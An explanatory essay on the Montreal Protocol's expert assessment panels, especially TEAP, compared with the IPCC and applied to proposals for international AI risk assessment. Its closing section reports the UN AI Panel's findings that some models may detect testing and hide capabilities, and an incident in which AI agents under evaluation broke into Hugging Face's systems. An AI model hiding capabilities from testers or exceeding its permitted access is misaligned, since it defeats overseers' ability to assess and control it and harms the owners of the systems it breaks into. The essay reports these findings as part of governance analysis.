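# The Montreal Protocol's assessment panels as a model for AI risk assessment

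## What are the Montreal Protocol's assessment panels, and how do they differ from the IPCC?

The 1987 Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer has three standing panels of experts. They report to the treaty's member states, which use the reports when deciding how fast to phase out ozone-depleting chemicals. Some writers on AI governance want similar panels to assess the risks of AI.

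### The treaty and its Article 6

For decades chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were the usual gas in refrigerators, spray cans and insulating foam. They do not burn, and they react with so little that they last long enough to drift up into the stratosphere. Ultraviolet light there splits the molecules and frees chlorine. A chlorine atom takes an oxygen atom from an ozone molecule, passes it to a loose oxygen atom and can then react with another ozone molecule, so one chlorine atom can destroy many thousands of them. Thinner ozone lets more ultraviolet light through to the ground. According to the *Summary report, 13–17 July 2026* (2026) from the Earth Negotiations Bulletin, a reporting service that covers UN environmental talks, the effects include more skin cancer and cataracts, weaker immune systems, and harm to crops, animals and ocean life.

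Scientists warned of damage to the ozone layer in the early 1970s. The Vienna Convention of 1985 committed governments to research and monitoring but required no cuts. The Montreal Protocol introduced binding controls two years later. At first these covered only halons, a family of fire-extinguishing gases, and some CFCs, and they applied only to developed countries. Developing countries ("Article 5 Parties") had a grace period, and in 1990 the Parties, the states that have accepted the Protocol's obligations, set up a Multilateral Fund to pay the extra costs of compliance. The list of controlled chemicals has since grown considerably. The Kigali Amendment of 2016 added hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which industry had adopted as replacements and which don't harm the ozone layer but warm the climate strongly. The Protocol now has 198 Parties, which make decisions together at a yearly Meeting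 of the Parties. According to the Ozone Secretariat, the treaty's administrative office, they have phased out 99.5 per cent of ozone-depleting substances.

Article 6 of the Montreal Protocol, quoted in the Ozone Secretariat's *The Technology and Economic Assessment Panel Primer*, requires the Parties to assess the treaty's control measures at least every four years from 1990, on the basis of "available scientific, environmental, technical and economic information". At least a year before each assessment, the Parties must convene panels of experts and decide their membership and tasks. The panels then have a year to report their conclusions to the Parties through the Secretariat. Read strictly, Article 6 makes the Parties responsible for the assessment itself, while the panels supply the material for it.

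The panels no longer follow that timetable. The first Meeting of the Parties endorsed them in 1989, and they have since become permanent. The Parties adopted the questions for the 2026 reports in October 2023, giving the panels about three years to answer them instead of the one year allowed by the treaty text.

### What each panel is for

The Scientific Assessment Panel (SAP) assesses the state of the ozone layer and of the gases that affect it. It draws on hundreds of scientists, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Scientific Assessment Panel (SAP)*. An older Secretariat page, which Our World in Data (2023) republished, describes the process. Four co-chairs plan the report and who will write it, with advice from a steering group of researchers. Several reviewers read each draft chapter. The panel then meets for a week, agrees on the conclusions of every chapter and finishes the executive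 summary. Government delegations do not negotiate the wording.

The Environmental Effects Assessment Panel (EEAP) assesses how ozone loss affects people, plants, animals and materials. It is more academic and more self-contained, with members mainly from universities and research institutes. According to the Ozone Secretariat's *Environmental Effects Assessment Panel (EEAP)*, chapter authors review one another's chapters, and the whole panel takes responsibility for the text.

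The Technology and Economic Assessment Panel (TEAP) assesses which substitutes for the chemicals exist, what they cost, whether they are safe, and how quickly an industry could switch. It formed in 1990, when separate panels for technology and economics merged.

The Parties' questions for 2026, which the Ozone Secretariat publishes as *Decision XXXV/3*, reflect this division. SAP is to project the future of the ozone layer and compare measured concentrations of gases with the emissions that countries report. EEAP is to assess, among other things, the build-up of very persistent breakdown products in water. TEAP's questions cover feasibility, costs, leak prevention and cooling equipment that will work in very hot countries.

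Article 6 does not explain why different people should assess the hazard and the remedies, but some of the reasons can be inferred. Measuring chlorine in the stratosphere and judging whether a foam factory can change its blowing agent require different expertise. Many people who understand the factory also work for an employer with a stake in the answer. If one panel produced both findings, a reader could not be sure whether a low estimate of the damage was based on atmospheric evidence or influenced by the cost of giving up the chemical. Separate panels keep the estimate of damage independent of the cost of substitutes and leave the Parties to weigh one against the other.

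The panels are separate, but they share work. When a Party reports a new substance that might harm ozone, SAP estimates its ozone-depleting potential and passes the figure to TEAP, which looks at how widely industry uses the substance and what could replace it. The panels' figures can also serve as a check on each other. For several years the atmosphere has held more HFC-23, a very potent greenhouse gas, than countries' reported emissions can account for. SAP estimates emissions from measurements in the air and TEAP estimates them from industrial data, and the gap between their results is itself a finding. At their meeting in Kigali in November 2026, the Parties asked SAP to analyze the gap further.

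### How TEAP works

The current terms of reference for the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel (TEAP) date from 2012, and the Ozone Secretariat publishes them as *Decision XXIV/8*. TEAP should have about 18 to 22 members, about half of them from developing countries. Its May progress report (Technology and Economic Assessment Panel, 2026) lists 21 members, 10 of them from developing countries. Most of the detailed work is done by Technical Options Committees of about 20 people each. The five current committees cover foams; fire suppression; methyl bromide, a fumigant; medical and chemical uses; and refrigeration, air conditioning and heat pumps. Each committee's two co-chairs sit on TEAP, along with TEAP's own co-chairs and a few senior experts, so the panel is largely made up of committee heads.

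Only Parties to the Protocol can nominate members of the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel (TEAP), and the Meeting of the Parties appoints them for up to four years at a time. TEAP's committee co-chairs choose their own ordinary members, in full consultation with each member's government. TEAP publishes a table of the expertise it has and lacks, so that governments nominate people who fill the gaps rather than whoever is available. Members serve as individuals, mostly as volunteers. They must not be current representatives of a Party or take instructions from a government, company or campaign group.

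They may, however, work for a company. Firms that make, sell or use the chemicals have much of the practical knowledge of substitutes, so TEAP recruits engineers from them. For example, the fire-suppression committee now expects the world's remaining stock of halon 1301, which aircraft still carry to put out fires, to run out around 2035, give or take four years. University chemists would have had trouble assembling the data for this estimate by themselves, because it came from airlines, oil and gas installations, nuclear power plants and shipbreaking yards.

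Panel members must follow detailed disclosure rules. They declare possible conflicts of interest every year, name whoever pays for their participation, and report any material change within 30 days. Possible conflicts include jobs, consultancies, patents, shares and advising a government on significant Protocol matters, but not strong opinions or past interests that no longer bear on the work. Members may withhold commercially confidential information, but they must declare the omission and stay out of all discussions and decisions on the topic. If consultation fails to settle a dispute about a TEAP member, three-quarters of the other TEAP members can exclude that person from an area of work, though the person may still answer colleagues' questions about it. The rules manage conflicts of interest while letting people with a stake in the work take part, but they rely on honest declarations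 and leave the final decision to the member's own colleagues.

TEAP and its committees meet without observers, write by consensus, and record minority views. TEAP can add comments to a committee's final report but must forward the report to the Parties unchanged, apart from editorial and factual corrections. It may offer technical recommendations when the Parties ask for them, but it "does not recommend policy" and does not judge national plans. Its advice can still come close to recommending policy. The panel's standard phrase is "parties may wish to consider", and in May 2026 the methyl bromide committee used it to suggest limits on an exemption for fumigating goods before shipment.

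TEAP publishes a progress report every May or June, in time for the summer working group where delegates prepare decisions for the year-end Meeting of the Parties. When a question needs a different mix of people, TEAP can appoint a task force, normally for no more than a year, and bring in outside experts.

One such task force dealt with the Multilateral Fund. In November 2025 the Parties set the terms for a study of how much money developing countries would need for 2027–2029. The following May, TEAP estimated a range of $1.282 billion to $1.755 billion. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin reported that delegates at the working group in Bangkok in July spent days going through the assumptions. Under questioning from Japan, TEAP conceded that it had been optimistic to assume that all 19 developing countries still outside the Kigali Amendment would ratify it. The United States called the scenarios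 "maximalist", while China, Indonesia and others wanted funding to match the needs that TEAP had identified. TEAP prepared a supplement for September. In November the Parties settled on $695 million, including $335 million carried over from earlier years. The total was little more than half the bottom of TEAP's May range, so the estimate did not bind the Parties, but it gave delegates a common set of numbers to argue over.

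### The 2026 assessments

All three panels are due to deliver their four-yearly reports by 31 December 2026. The Parties will consider them in 2027, along with a joint synthesis of the main findings. SAP's authors held their final meeting in Geneva from 20 to 24 July, according to *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026), the assessment's website at NOAA (the US ocean and atmosphere agency). The site already has the 55-page executive summary of SAP's report. In November 2025, TEAP briefed the Parties in Nairobi on its part of the assessment, the Earth Negotiations Bulletin (2025) reported.

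At Kigali the Parties decided to restructure TEAP's committee on medical and chemical uses, and to have its committees on methyl bromide and foams report every two years unless the Parties need something sooner. One reason for the wider search for savings is that the Secretariat warned in July that, on present trends, the trust fund that pays for the Protocol's operations would fall below its required reserve by 2031. The methyl bromide committee's workload has also fallen. It used to judge requests for exemptions regularly, but received none in 2026.

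### The comparison with the IPCC

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) is the usual model in discussions of international assessment. The World Meteorological Organization and the UN Environment Programme founded it in 1988, and its members are now 195 governments. Scientists write its reports without pay in three working groups, which cover the physical climate, impacts and adaptation, and cutting emissions. Like the Montreal Protocol's panels, the IPCC therefore assesses the hazard separately from the remedies.

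The two systems differ somewhat in who commissions the work. The IPCC's member governments decide in plenary which reports to produce, and they approve the outlines. Parties to the climate treaties can request a report, as they did in 2015 for the one on 1.5°C of warming, but the IPCC is separate from those treaties and its plenary decides whether to accept. The ozone panels take their questions from the Meeting of the Parties, which will later have to act on the answers and so asks narrower questions.

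The ozone panels and the IPCC differ most in how their text is approved. Government delegates approve the summary of each major IPCC report line by line, in sessions that last for days, while scientists check that the wording still fits the underlying chapters. The procedure is slow, and critics say it blunts the findings, but a government that has agreed to every sentence cannot easily disown the summary later. Governments do not approve the ozone panels' text this way. They exert influence earlier, through nominations and the questions they set, and later, by cross-examining the authors, as they did in Bangkok.

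A full IPCC cycle takes about five to seven years, though the sixth ran from 2015 to 2023. The main ozone assessments take four years, which is only somewhat quicker. TEAP's yearly work is much faster, and a question raised in November usually gets a written answer by the following summer. The IPCC can publish special reports between its main ones, but the report on 1.5°C took almost three years from request to publication.

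The IPCC does assess specific options. In 2022 its working group on mitigation compared dozens of them, from solar power to protecting forests, by cost and by the emissions they could cut before 2030. In 2005 the IPCC and TEAP wrote a joint report on substitutes for ozone-depleting chemicals. But IPCC reports are meant to stay neutral on policy, and they describe options for the world or for large regions, while TEAP can evaluate a single piece of equipment. For example, Canada submitted a process that destroys unwanted gases with a steam plasma arc. TEAP's chemicals committee evaluated it in the May 2026 report, and the Parties approved it in November.

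The IPCC has informed treaty negotiations since its first report, in 1990, which helped to prepare the climate convention of 1992. In 2023 the countries in the Paris Agreement took their benchmark of a 43 per cent cut in emissions by 2030 from its latest assessment. But each country sets its own target under that agreement, so a new IPCC finding does not lead directly to new obligations. The Parties to the Montreal Protocol can tighten the controls on a chemical already on the list by an "adjustment", which takes effect without new ratification. Much of the difference in influence between the IPCC and the Montreal panels may therefore come from the treaties they serve, and less from how their experts work.

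## How do the panels' findings change what countries must do?

The ozone panels advise the Parties to the Protocol, who make the decisions. The panels' reports are not binding, but Article 2(9) sets out how their advice can lead to an adjustment.

### From report to obligation

The current *Article 2* of the Montreal Protocol, published by the UN Environment Programme, lets the Parties make two kinds of change "based on the assessments" made under Article 6. They may adjust the figures for how strongly each listed chemical depletes ozone or warms the climate. They may also change how much of a chemical countries can produce or consume, and by when. When a Party proposes a change, the Secretariat must send the proposal to all the others at least six months before the meeting that will consider it.

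At the meeting, the Parties must make every effort to reach consensus and can vote only as a last resort. A proposal then needs the support of two-thirds of the Parties present and voting, including a majority of the developing countries and a majority of the developed ones. The 1987 text instead required the two-thirds to account for at least half of total consumption of the chemicals, which favored the heaviest users. An amendment replaced that test with the double majority, so neither group of countries can now outvote the other. No single country can veto a proposal once it goes to a vote.

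The UN Secretary-General, as the treaty's depositary, then notifies every Party. The adjustment takes effect six months after the notice, unless the decision sets another date, and it binds even a Party that voted against it.

The phrase "based on" ties the Parties' decisions only loosely to the assessments. The Parties can adopt a proposal without any panel's endorsement, and no panel can block one. They can also take no action after an alarming report.

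Adding a new chemical requires an amendment under Article 2(10). This too must be based on the assessments, but it binds only the states that ratify it. The Parties adopted both adjustments and an amendment at their 1997 meeting. The United Nations notice that followed set the adjustments to take effect six months later, while the amendment had to wait for ratifications. Ten years later, 157 of the 191 Parties had ratified it, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 17–21 September 2007* (2007).

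An amendment brings a group of chemicals into the treaty, and adjustments can then tighten the controls on that group. An adjustment therefore binds only states that have ratified the amendment. For example, adjustments to the HFC controls would not bind the 19 developing countries still outside the Kigali Amendment.

### The 2007 adjustment

Hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs) were a temporary replacement for CFCs in refrigerators, air conditioners and foam, chosen because they damage ozone less. They still do some damage, and they also warm the climate. By the mid-2000s developing countries' use of HCFCs was growing fast, and these countries did not have to stop until 2040.

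In 2006 SAP reported that chlorine in the atmosphere would return to its pre-1980 level 10 to 15 years later than scientists had thought. The Parties noted this "with concern" in UNEP's *Decision XVIII/12* and asked TEAP what could be done, with a focus on HCFCs.

In August 2007, seventeen experts on a TEAP task force compared three faster timetables for phasing out HCFCs in developing countries (*Report of the Task Force on HCFC Issues*, 2007). They measured the emissions avoided in tonnes weighted by each chemical's effect on ozone. Freezing use in 2012 but keeping the 2040 end date would avoid about 75,000 weighted tonnes of emissions from refrigeration by 2050. Cutting use in a straight line from 2021 to 2030 would avoid about 348,000, and doing so from 2016 to 2025 about 468,000. The fastest option could bring the ozone layer's recovery forward by up to 3.3 years and avoid emissions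 equivalent to some 18 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide. TEAP did not estimate the cost of any option, and it warned that a few specialist uses had no workable substitute.

The Parties met in Montreal a month later, from 17 to 21 September, with six proposals to consider. Under the six-month rule, these must have gone out by about mid-March, well before the task force finished. Governments had therefore taken positions before they saw the final analysis, which gave them a way to compare the proposals.

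Most of the bargaining took place in private and concerned money, the baseline year and the size of the cuts. China, the largest producer, had opposed a faster phase-out. According to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin, China was more flexible than some expected and secured promises of funding and access to alternatives in return. UNEP's *Decision XIX/6* records the deal, which combined a new schedule with a pledge that the Multilateral Fund would be "stable and sufficient" to meet the agreed extra costs.

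| | Before | After the 2007 adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| Developing countries: baseline | 2015 level | Average of 2009 and 2010 |
| Developing countries: freeze | 2016 | 2013 |
| Developing countries: interim cuts | None | 10% by 2015, 35% by 2020, 67.5% by 2025 |
| Developing countries: phase-out | 2040 | 2030, with an average of 2.5% a year for servicing old equipment until 2040 |
| Developed countries: cut by 2010 | 65% | 75% |
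| Developed countries: cut by 2015 | 90% | 90% |
| Developed countries: phase-out | 99.5% by 2020, the rest by 2030 | 2020, with 0.5% for servicing old equipment until 2030 |

The adjustment took effect in May 2008. It changed developing countries' obligations the most, although delegates celebrated it as a ten-year acceleration for everyone. A comparison by EFCTC, a European industry body, shows that developed countries' main new obligation was to cut an extra ten percentage points in 2010. Developing countries were given both earlier dates and an earlier baseline. Because their use was still rising, the earlier baseline meant that every later cut would start from a lower level.

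The schedule matches none of the three that TEAP had modeled. The Parties also did not adopt its suggestion that separate timetables for each industry might work better than one for the whole group of chemicals.

*The global search and commercialization of alternatives and substitutes for ozone-depleting substances* (Andersen, Sherman and colleagues, 2018) gives an insider's account of how much the panels contributed to the acceleration. In 2006 Stephen Andersen, then a co-chair of TEAP, wanted SAP's report to show how much the Protocol had done for the climate, but SAP could use only peer-reviewed work and nobody had published an estimate. So he helped assemble a team, led by the Dutch scientist Guus Velders, to write a paper with one. It came out in 2007, and delegates heard its results at that summer's working group. Andersen and colleagues call the paper "the motivation" for the acceleration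 in one passage and one of several factors in another. The second description is more plausible, given the funding pledge and the US delegation's wish for climate action outside the climate treaty.

In this episode, a panel member also supplied evidence and then judged it. At the September meeting, Andersen reported that TEAP recommended a faster phase-out, which seems to conflict with the panel's current rule against recommending policy.

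### Methyl bromide

The critical-use exemption for methyl bromide is the closest link between a panel's number and a country's obligation. Farmers used this gas to sterilize soil before planting strawberries, tomatoes and peppers, and millers used it to kill insects in their mills. Developed countries had to give it up by 1 January 2005, except for uses the Parties agreed were critical. A government would nominate a use and a tonnage, TEAP's methyl bromide committee would recommend all, some or none of that amount, and the Parties would approve a figure for that year. The Parties did not need to adjust the Protocol, because its article on methyl bromide already allows them to permit such uses.

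The criteria, which TEAP's *Critical Use Nominations for Methyl Bromide* (2004) reprints, had two main parts. Losing the gas had to cause a "significant market disruption", and the user had to have no technically and economically feasible alternative. The nominating government decided the first part itself, so TEAP could judge only the second and had no say on the question where national interest counted most. The second part was also hard to judge, because in late 2004 the Parties still had not agreed on what "economically feasible" meant. *Economics of the "Critical Use" of Methyl Bromide under the Montreal Protocol* (Decanio and Norman, 2005) proposed weighing users' costs against what people would pay to avoid the damage.

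The United States was by far the largest applicant. For 2006 the U.S. government (2004) asked for roughly 9,400 tonnes, 37 per cent of the amount it had used in 1991. In its corrected table, TEAP recommended 6,897.68 tonnes and turned down 2,182.92. The remaining few hundred tonnes probably belonged to nominations the committee felt unable to assess.

In Prague in November 2004 the Parties permitted 6,897.68 tonnes, as UNEP's *Decision XVI/2* records. The same decision gave interim approval to further American uses totalling 2,194.583 tonnes, exactly the amount that TEAP's table had marked "not recommended" before the correction. The Parties asked the committee to review those uses again and called an extraordinary meeting for July 2005 to settle them. The campaign group PAN North America put the final American allowance for 2006 at 8,075 tonnes, about 17 per cent above the panel's original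 recommendation. Some of the increase may reflect new evidence, since governments could submit more data for the second review.

The pressure worked mostly through procedure. UNEP's *Decision XVI/2* gave a nominating government the right to meet the committee before it finished its deliberations. It also noted that where the committee could not justify a recommendation technically and economically, "particular consideration should be given to the Party's nomination", so doubt now favored the applicant. The committee had been lenient even before that. Governments were supposed to show they were working on alternatives, but TEAP did not reject any nominations for failing to do so, although many contained thin plans or none.

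Later decisions departed from the committee's advice in both directions. In 2006 every Party that challenged the committee's recommendations got more than it had advised for some uses. In 2007 the large users together got less than the committee had advised, and the United States got 20 per cent less than it had asked for, the Earth Negotiations Bulletin reported. Exemptions fell from about 7,500 tonnes for 2008 to 4,400 for 2009, and by 2026 nobody was applying for them.

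The growers' forecasts of ruin were wrong, at least in California. *Moving away from methyl bromide* (2012) compared industry predictions with outcomes for the state's strawberry growers and found that yields, acreage, exports and revenues all rose while methyl bromide use fell.

The dispute also tested the rules on conflicts of interest. Committee members had to declare any involvement in that year's nominations at national, regional or company level, in addition to their normal disclosures. TEAP barred a few of them from reviewing particular cases, which is evidence both that the safeguard worked and that people involved in the applications sat on the committee. Canada proposed formal disclosure guidelines in 2005, but the Parties postponed them, and the detailed rules now in force date from 2012. Funding was a related problem. In 2007 Switzerland asked the Parties to help pay for the committee's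 meetings and its experts' travel, but the United States objected and the proposal was withdrawn. Experts without public funding have to find an employer or sponsor to pay, and those most willing may have something at stake.

### The CFC-11 surprise

By 2010 every country was supposed to have stopped producing CFC-11, a gas once commonly used to make foam. In May 2018 Stephen Montzka and colleagues reported in *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11* that annual emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes, or a quarter, since 2012, which meant that someone was almost certainly producing it again.

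The discovery came from air-monitoring stations run by research agencies, and no panel had commissioned it. In November 2018 the Parties asked SAP to review the atmospheric evidence and TEAP to look for possible sources. In its final report the following September, TEAP's task force concluded that leaks from old foam and equipment could not plausibly explain the rise, and that the most likely cause was new production for use in insulating foam (TEAP, 2019).

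In a separate study, *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations* (2019), Matthew Rigby and colleagues used measurements from stations in South Korea and Japan to trace at least 40 to 60 per cent of the global increase in CFC-11 emissions to eastern China, mainly the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. The rest was not located, partly because much of the world has no station near enough to detect such emissions. China stepped up inspections and enforcement, and by 2019 global emissions had fallen back to about their level before the rise.

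In this case, the panels could not lead the Parties to a stricter rule, because the limit was already zero, but they helped show that someone was breaking it. They had no power to enter a factory, and the Parties and their Implementation Committee decide whether a country is in breach. The case is good evidence for keeping independent measurements alongside countries' own reports, but the quick response also depended on China's willingness to act.

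### Did the panels make the treaty work?

The assessment panels cannot have caused the Montreal Protocol, because governments signed it before the panels existed. The United States had banned most CFC spray cans in 1978, and the discovery of the Antarctic ozone hole in 1985 had alarmed the public well beyond the countries already acting.

Peter Haas's account of expert influence, *Banning Chlorofluorocarbons* (1992), mainly concerns this early period. Haas argued that an "epistemic community", a network of atmospheric scientists and sympathetic officials who shared a view of the danger, shaped the American position and the negotiations. These people had influence because they held posts in bodies such as UNEP and the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), or had access to people who did. If Haas is right, expertise mattered a great deal, but that doesn't support any particular panel design.

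Edward Parson's *Protecting the Ozone Layer* (2003) makes the stronger case for the panels, looking at what happened after 1987. The first controls gave companies a reason to look for substitutes. TEAP's committees brought the companies' engineers together to solve shared problems, and they found they could cut ozone-depleting chemicals faster than expected. TEAP reported this to the Parties, who tightened the controls, giving companies a reason to look harder. On this account, the committees helped create the feasible options they then assessed.

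Halons are a good example. The halon committee's co-chairs were Thomas Morehouse, who was responsible for the US Air Force's halon phase-out, and Gary Taylor, who chaired a committee that set fire-protection standards for halon. According to Andersen and colleagues, the two organized the research needed to stop releasing halon in tests and training, the source of 90 per cent of emissions. Experts from the solvents committee showed that water sprinklers could protect most electronic equipment. The Parties then agreed to end halon production in developed countries by 1994, two years before the deadline for CFCs.

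There are two reasons for caution. The first is that Andersen co-chaired the solvents committee and is describing work by colleagues. The second is that Morehouse and Taylor could change practice because of their other jobs, so some of the credit belongs to the committee's membership rather than to what it wrote. Mostafa Tolba, then UNEP's director, had favored experts from organizations that had already pledged to give up the chemicals, and a panel of such experts will tend to find that change is possible.

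The usual rival explanation is that substitutes were cheap. This fits spray cans well, because other propellants cost so much less than CFCs that Mexico's industry led its own switch. It fits other uses less well. In 1987 an expert team convened by the EPA expected the replacement chemicals to cost three to five times as much as CFCs. Andersen and colleagues estimate that other fluorinated chemicals replaced CFCs in only about 15 per cent of the old uses. For the rest, users adopted a different technology, contained the gas better or did without. Much of the low cost therefore came from the search for alternatives, as Parson argues, although company laboratories and government programs did a large share of the searching.

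The chemicals had few producers, and the panels had no part in that. Nearly all the countries that made the chemicals or used them heavily signed at the start, and a few multinationals controlled much of the demand elsewhere. In Thailand, for instance, 80 to 90 per cent of the use of ozone-depleting solvents was for export goods made by such companies. The Protocol's restrictions on trade with non-members also predate the panels, and they made staying out costly. Developing countries accepted firm deadlines largely because of the Multilateral Fund, as the 2007 bargain shows.

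Methyl bromide offers the closest thing to a controlled comparison with halons, because the treaty, parent panel and decision procedure were the same. Gareau (2010) contrasts the successful CFC phase-out with the delayed one for methyl bromide, and attributes the delay to a shift in the negotiations toward protecting individual users from economic loss. The users also differed, since the Air Force wanted to get rid of halon, while American strawberry growers wanted to keep their fumigant and had a government that would argue for them. TEAP could speed up a change that the main users had already accepted, but when determined users had a powerful government's support, it could only narrow the exemptions year by year.

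## What has been proposed for AI, and what do existing AI panels do?

Several writers on AI governance have mentioned the Montreal Protocol, but they have said little about its panels and almost nothing about TEAP. Two international assessments of AI now exist, and neither reports to a body that can change what countries must do.

### Who has cited the ozone panels

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) describes four international bodies that AI might need. Its authors worked at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and several universities. One proposed body, a Commission on Frontier AI, would bring experts together to establish a scientific position on the opportunities and risks of advanced AI and how to manage them. The paper names the IPCC, the biodiversity panel IPBES, and SAP as possible models. It mentions SAP in only one clause, with the initials misprinted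 as "SAS". Its practical lessons come from the other two panels: IPBES's early work on a common vocabulary, and the IPCC's line-by-line approval as an option if legitimacy matters most.

The Commission would cover topics including how AI could help poorer countries develop, whether regulation slows innovation, and which capabilities have both civilian and harmful uses. Ho and colleagues thought the Commission was needed because experts disagreed widely, even about whether AI could cause human extinction, and because governments might have to act before some of the harms appeared.

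The proposal for the Commission described two likely problems. The first was that there was little research to assess. The latest IPCC assessment had 234 authors and drew on 14,000 papers. The study of advanced AI's risks had nothing comparable, so the Commission might have to build up the field itself through conferences and research agendas. The second was that if governments nominated the experts, as they do for the IPCC, the Commission would have no mature discipline like climate science to help it resist political pressure. A broad membership would give the Commission legitimacy but could make real agreement harder to reach.

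Ho and colleagues therefore doubted that a widely representative Commission could build a consensus. They suggested that the pace of AI might call for "less institutionalized and politically authoritative scientific advisory panels", but gave no example. The ozone panels only partly fit that description. Governments do not negotiate the panels' text, but a treaty gives the panels a permanent role and a timetable.

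A separate Advanced AI Governance Organization would set international standards, help countries apply them and perhaps monitor compliance. Its models include the International Civil Aviation Organization and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Because standard-setting is slow, the proposal suggests that this body might need to work with faster-moving experts. The proposal does not explain how the Commission's findings would reach the organization or what it would have to do with them. Article 2(9) of the Montreal Protocol settles this for the ozone panels. The proposal therefore includes a counterpart to one of those panels but leaves out the procedure that gives them much of their influence.

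The discussion of the Commission also leaves out TEAP. A counterpart for AI would assess which safeguards work, what they cost a developer, and how soon the whole industry could adopt them, but nobody appears to have designed one.

Later references to the ozone treaty are more general. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) attributes the Protocol's success to scientific consensus, available alternatives and financial help for developing countries, and suggests similar economic arrangements for AI. *Foundations of Scientific Consensus for International Cooperation*, a UN University policy brief by Velasco, Fournier-Tombs and colleagues (2025), lists the Protocol among the treaties that have their own scientific panels but doesn't discuss it further. The brief also points out that an AI panel will need industry's expertise while managing its conflicts of interest. According to the brief, earlier panels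 have not fully confronted this problem because they dealt mainly with academic and public-sector science. Oddly, it leaves out TEAP, which includes company engineers and has been dealing with this problem since 1990.

### A proposal for two reports

In July 2024 the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank, and Oxford's AI Governance Initiative held a workshop on how to assess AI's risks internationally. In the resulting paper, *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks*, Pouget, Dennis and colleagues (2024) concluded that no single institution could carry out this assessment alone.

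The paper describes conflicts between the goals of an assessment. Involving many countries builds political support but slows the work. A report confined to advanced AI is easier to write, but it may put off governments that worry more about missing AI's benefits. A broader report gives governments more to disagree about. Official assessments usually rely on peer-reviewed research, but AI researchers often publish without waiting for peer review, and companies keep much of the latest evidence private.

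Pouget and colleagues therefore recommended two reports. The UN would produce a broad one every few years, covering benefits as well as risks, and governments would help write it, roughly as they do at the IPCC. Negotiating the text would be slow, but they valued the negotiation because the officials involved would also work on AI in other forums and at home. A separate body would publish the second report at least once a year, covering only the risks of advanced AI. Independent academics would control the text, and governments might only endorse the questions. This would leave the academics freer to make forecasts. Critics accuse the IPCC of making its forecasts too optimistic for the sake of political compromise.

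The second report would work much like SAP's, with governments setting the questions and scientists writing the answers, although the paper does not make this comparison. It considers the network of government AI safety institutes, the OECD and the International Science Council as possible hosts, but none meets all its criteria. It proposes keeping the two reports separate but connected, for instance through an agreement for the UN to formally request the annual report. It also suggests that trusted intermediaries collect confidential company data and remove sensitive details before publication.

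Pouget and colleagues examine four existing bodies as models: the IPCC, IPBES, the UN's committee on atomic radiation (UNSCEAR) and the Scientific Committee on Antarctic Research (SCAR). They do not include the ozone panels. Governments commission UNSCEAR's reports and comment on drafts but do not approve them. Pouget and colleagues thought this lighter arrangement would suit AI less well, because radiation science is fairly stable and UNSCEAR avoids questions of economic benefit.

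SCAR is the only one of the four that the paper describes as advising a treaty system, and its record is discouraging. Its findings on climate change in Antarctica have been robust, but governments have been negotiating over protected areas in the Southern Ocean since 2002. A comparison with the ozone panels would have been useful, since only about a year passed between SAP's 2006 warning and the faster HCFC phase-out. One likely reason is that the commission responsible for the Southern Ocean decides by consensus, while the Parties to the Montreal Protocol can vote.

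### The UN AI Panel

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) recommended supermajority voting instead of the consensus the IPCC uses, partly because an AI panel would deal with questions beyond the scope of a traditional scientific body. Governments ultimately got no vote on the text of the panel's reports.

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the UN AI Panel) in August 2025. The founding resolution, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), gives it 40 members who serve three-year terms in their personal capacity. They must produce one "policy-relevant but non‑prescriptive" report a year on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI, based on existing research, and may add thematic briefs. The panel's mandate excludes military AI.

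More than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied to join the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, according to its *FAQ*. The Secretary-General recommended 40, whom the Assembly appointed in February 2026. No more than two can share a nationality or an affiliation. At their first meeting, on 3 March, the members elected as co-chairs Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and one of Ho's co-authors in 2023, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize. Members must disclose conflicts of interest when nominated and throughout their term, but the resolution has no equivalent of TEAP's procedure for excluding a member from a particular topic.

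The United States objected to the panel. The Philippine newspaper Inquirer quotes an American representative as saying that the country would not "cede authority over AI to international bodies" open to influence by authoritarian governments. The representative also complained that the selection of members had not been transparent. The panel has no authority over AI, so the first complaint applies better to a future body with more power. Two of the 40 members are American and two are Chinese.

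The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) published its preliminary report on 1 July 2026, four months after it first met. The panel describes the text as a "broad consensus", which means no member has to endorse every point. The UN does not review or approve the findings.

The report concludes that AI's capabilities are growing faster than anyone's ability to measure or govern them. Companies design most of the safety tests for their own models, and government experts mainly see the results developers choose to share. Some models may also recognize when they are being tested and could then hide what they can do. The panel describes an "evidence dilemma", in which governments need evidence to make good decisions but it may arrive too late to be useful.

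Parts of the report resemble TEAP's work. It compares four ways of releasing a model, from fully closed to fully open, by how much control outsiders gain and how well the developer can still prevent misuse. It also lists ways to improve testing, such as more realistic test environments and monitoring after release. It notes that realistic tests are expensive to build, but the list includes no cost estimates or dates by which developers could adopt the improvements. TEAP's reports include these details because the Parties ask for them.

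The panel's first thematic brief followed on 21 September. It discusses an incident in which AI agents, during an evaluation at OpenAI, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Global Issues' *UN panel calls for stronger safeguards as AI agents advance* (2026) dates the hack to between May and July. The brief found that a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it had occurred together in a real system, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026). The panel considered that stopping the incident gave no assurance that people could keep control of more capable agents. The brief does not predict a severe loss of control, but it does not treat the uncertainty as reassuring either. It attributes part of the problem to neglect of basic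 cybersecurity.

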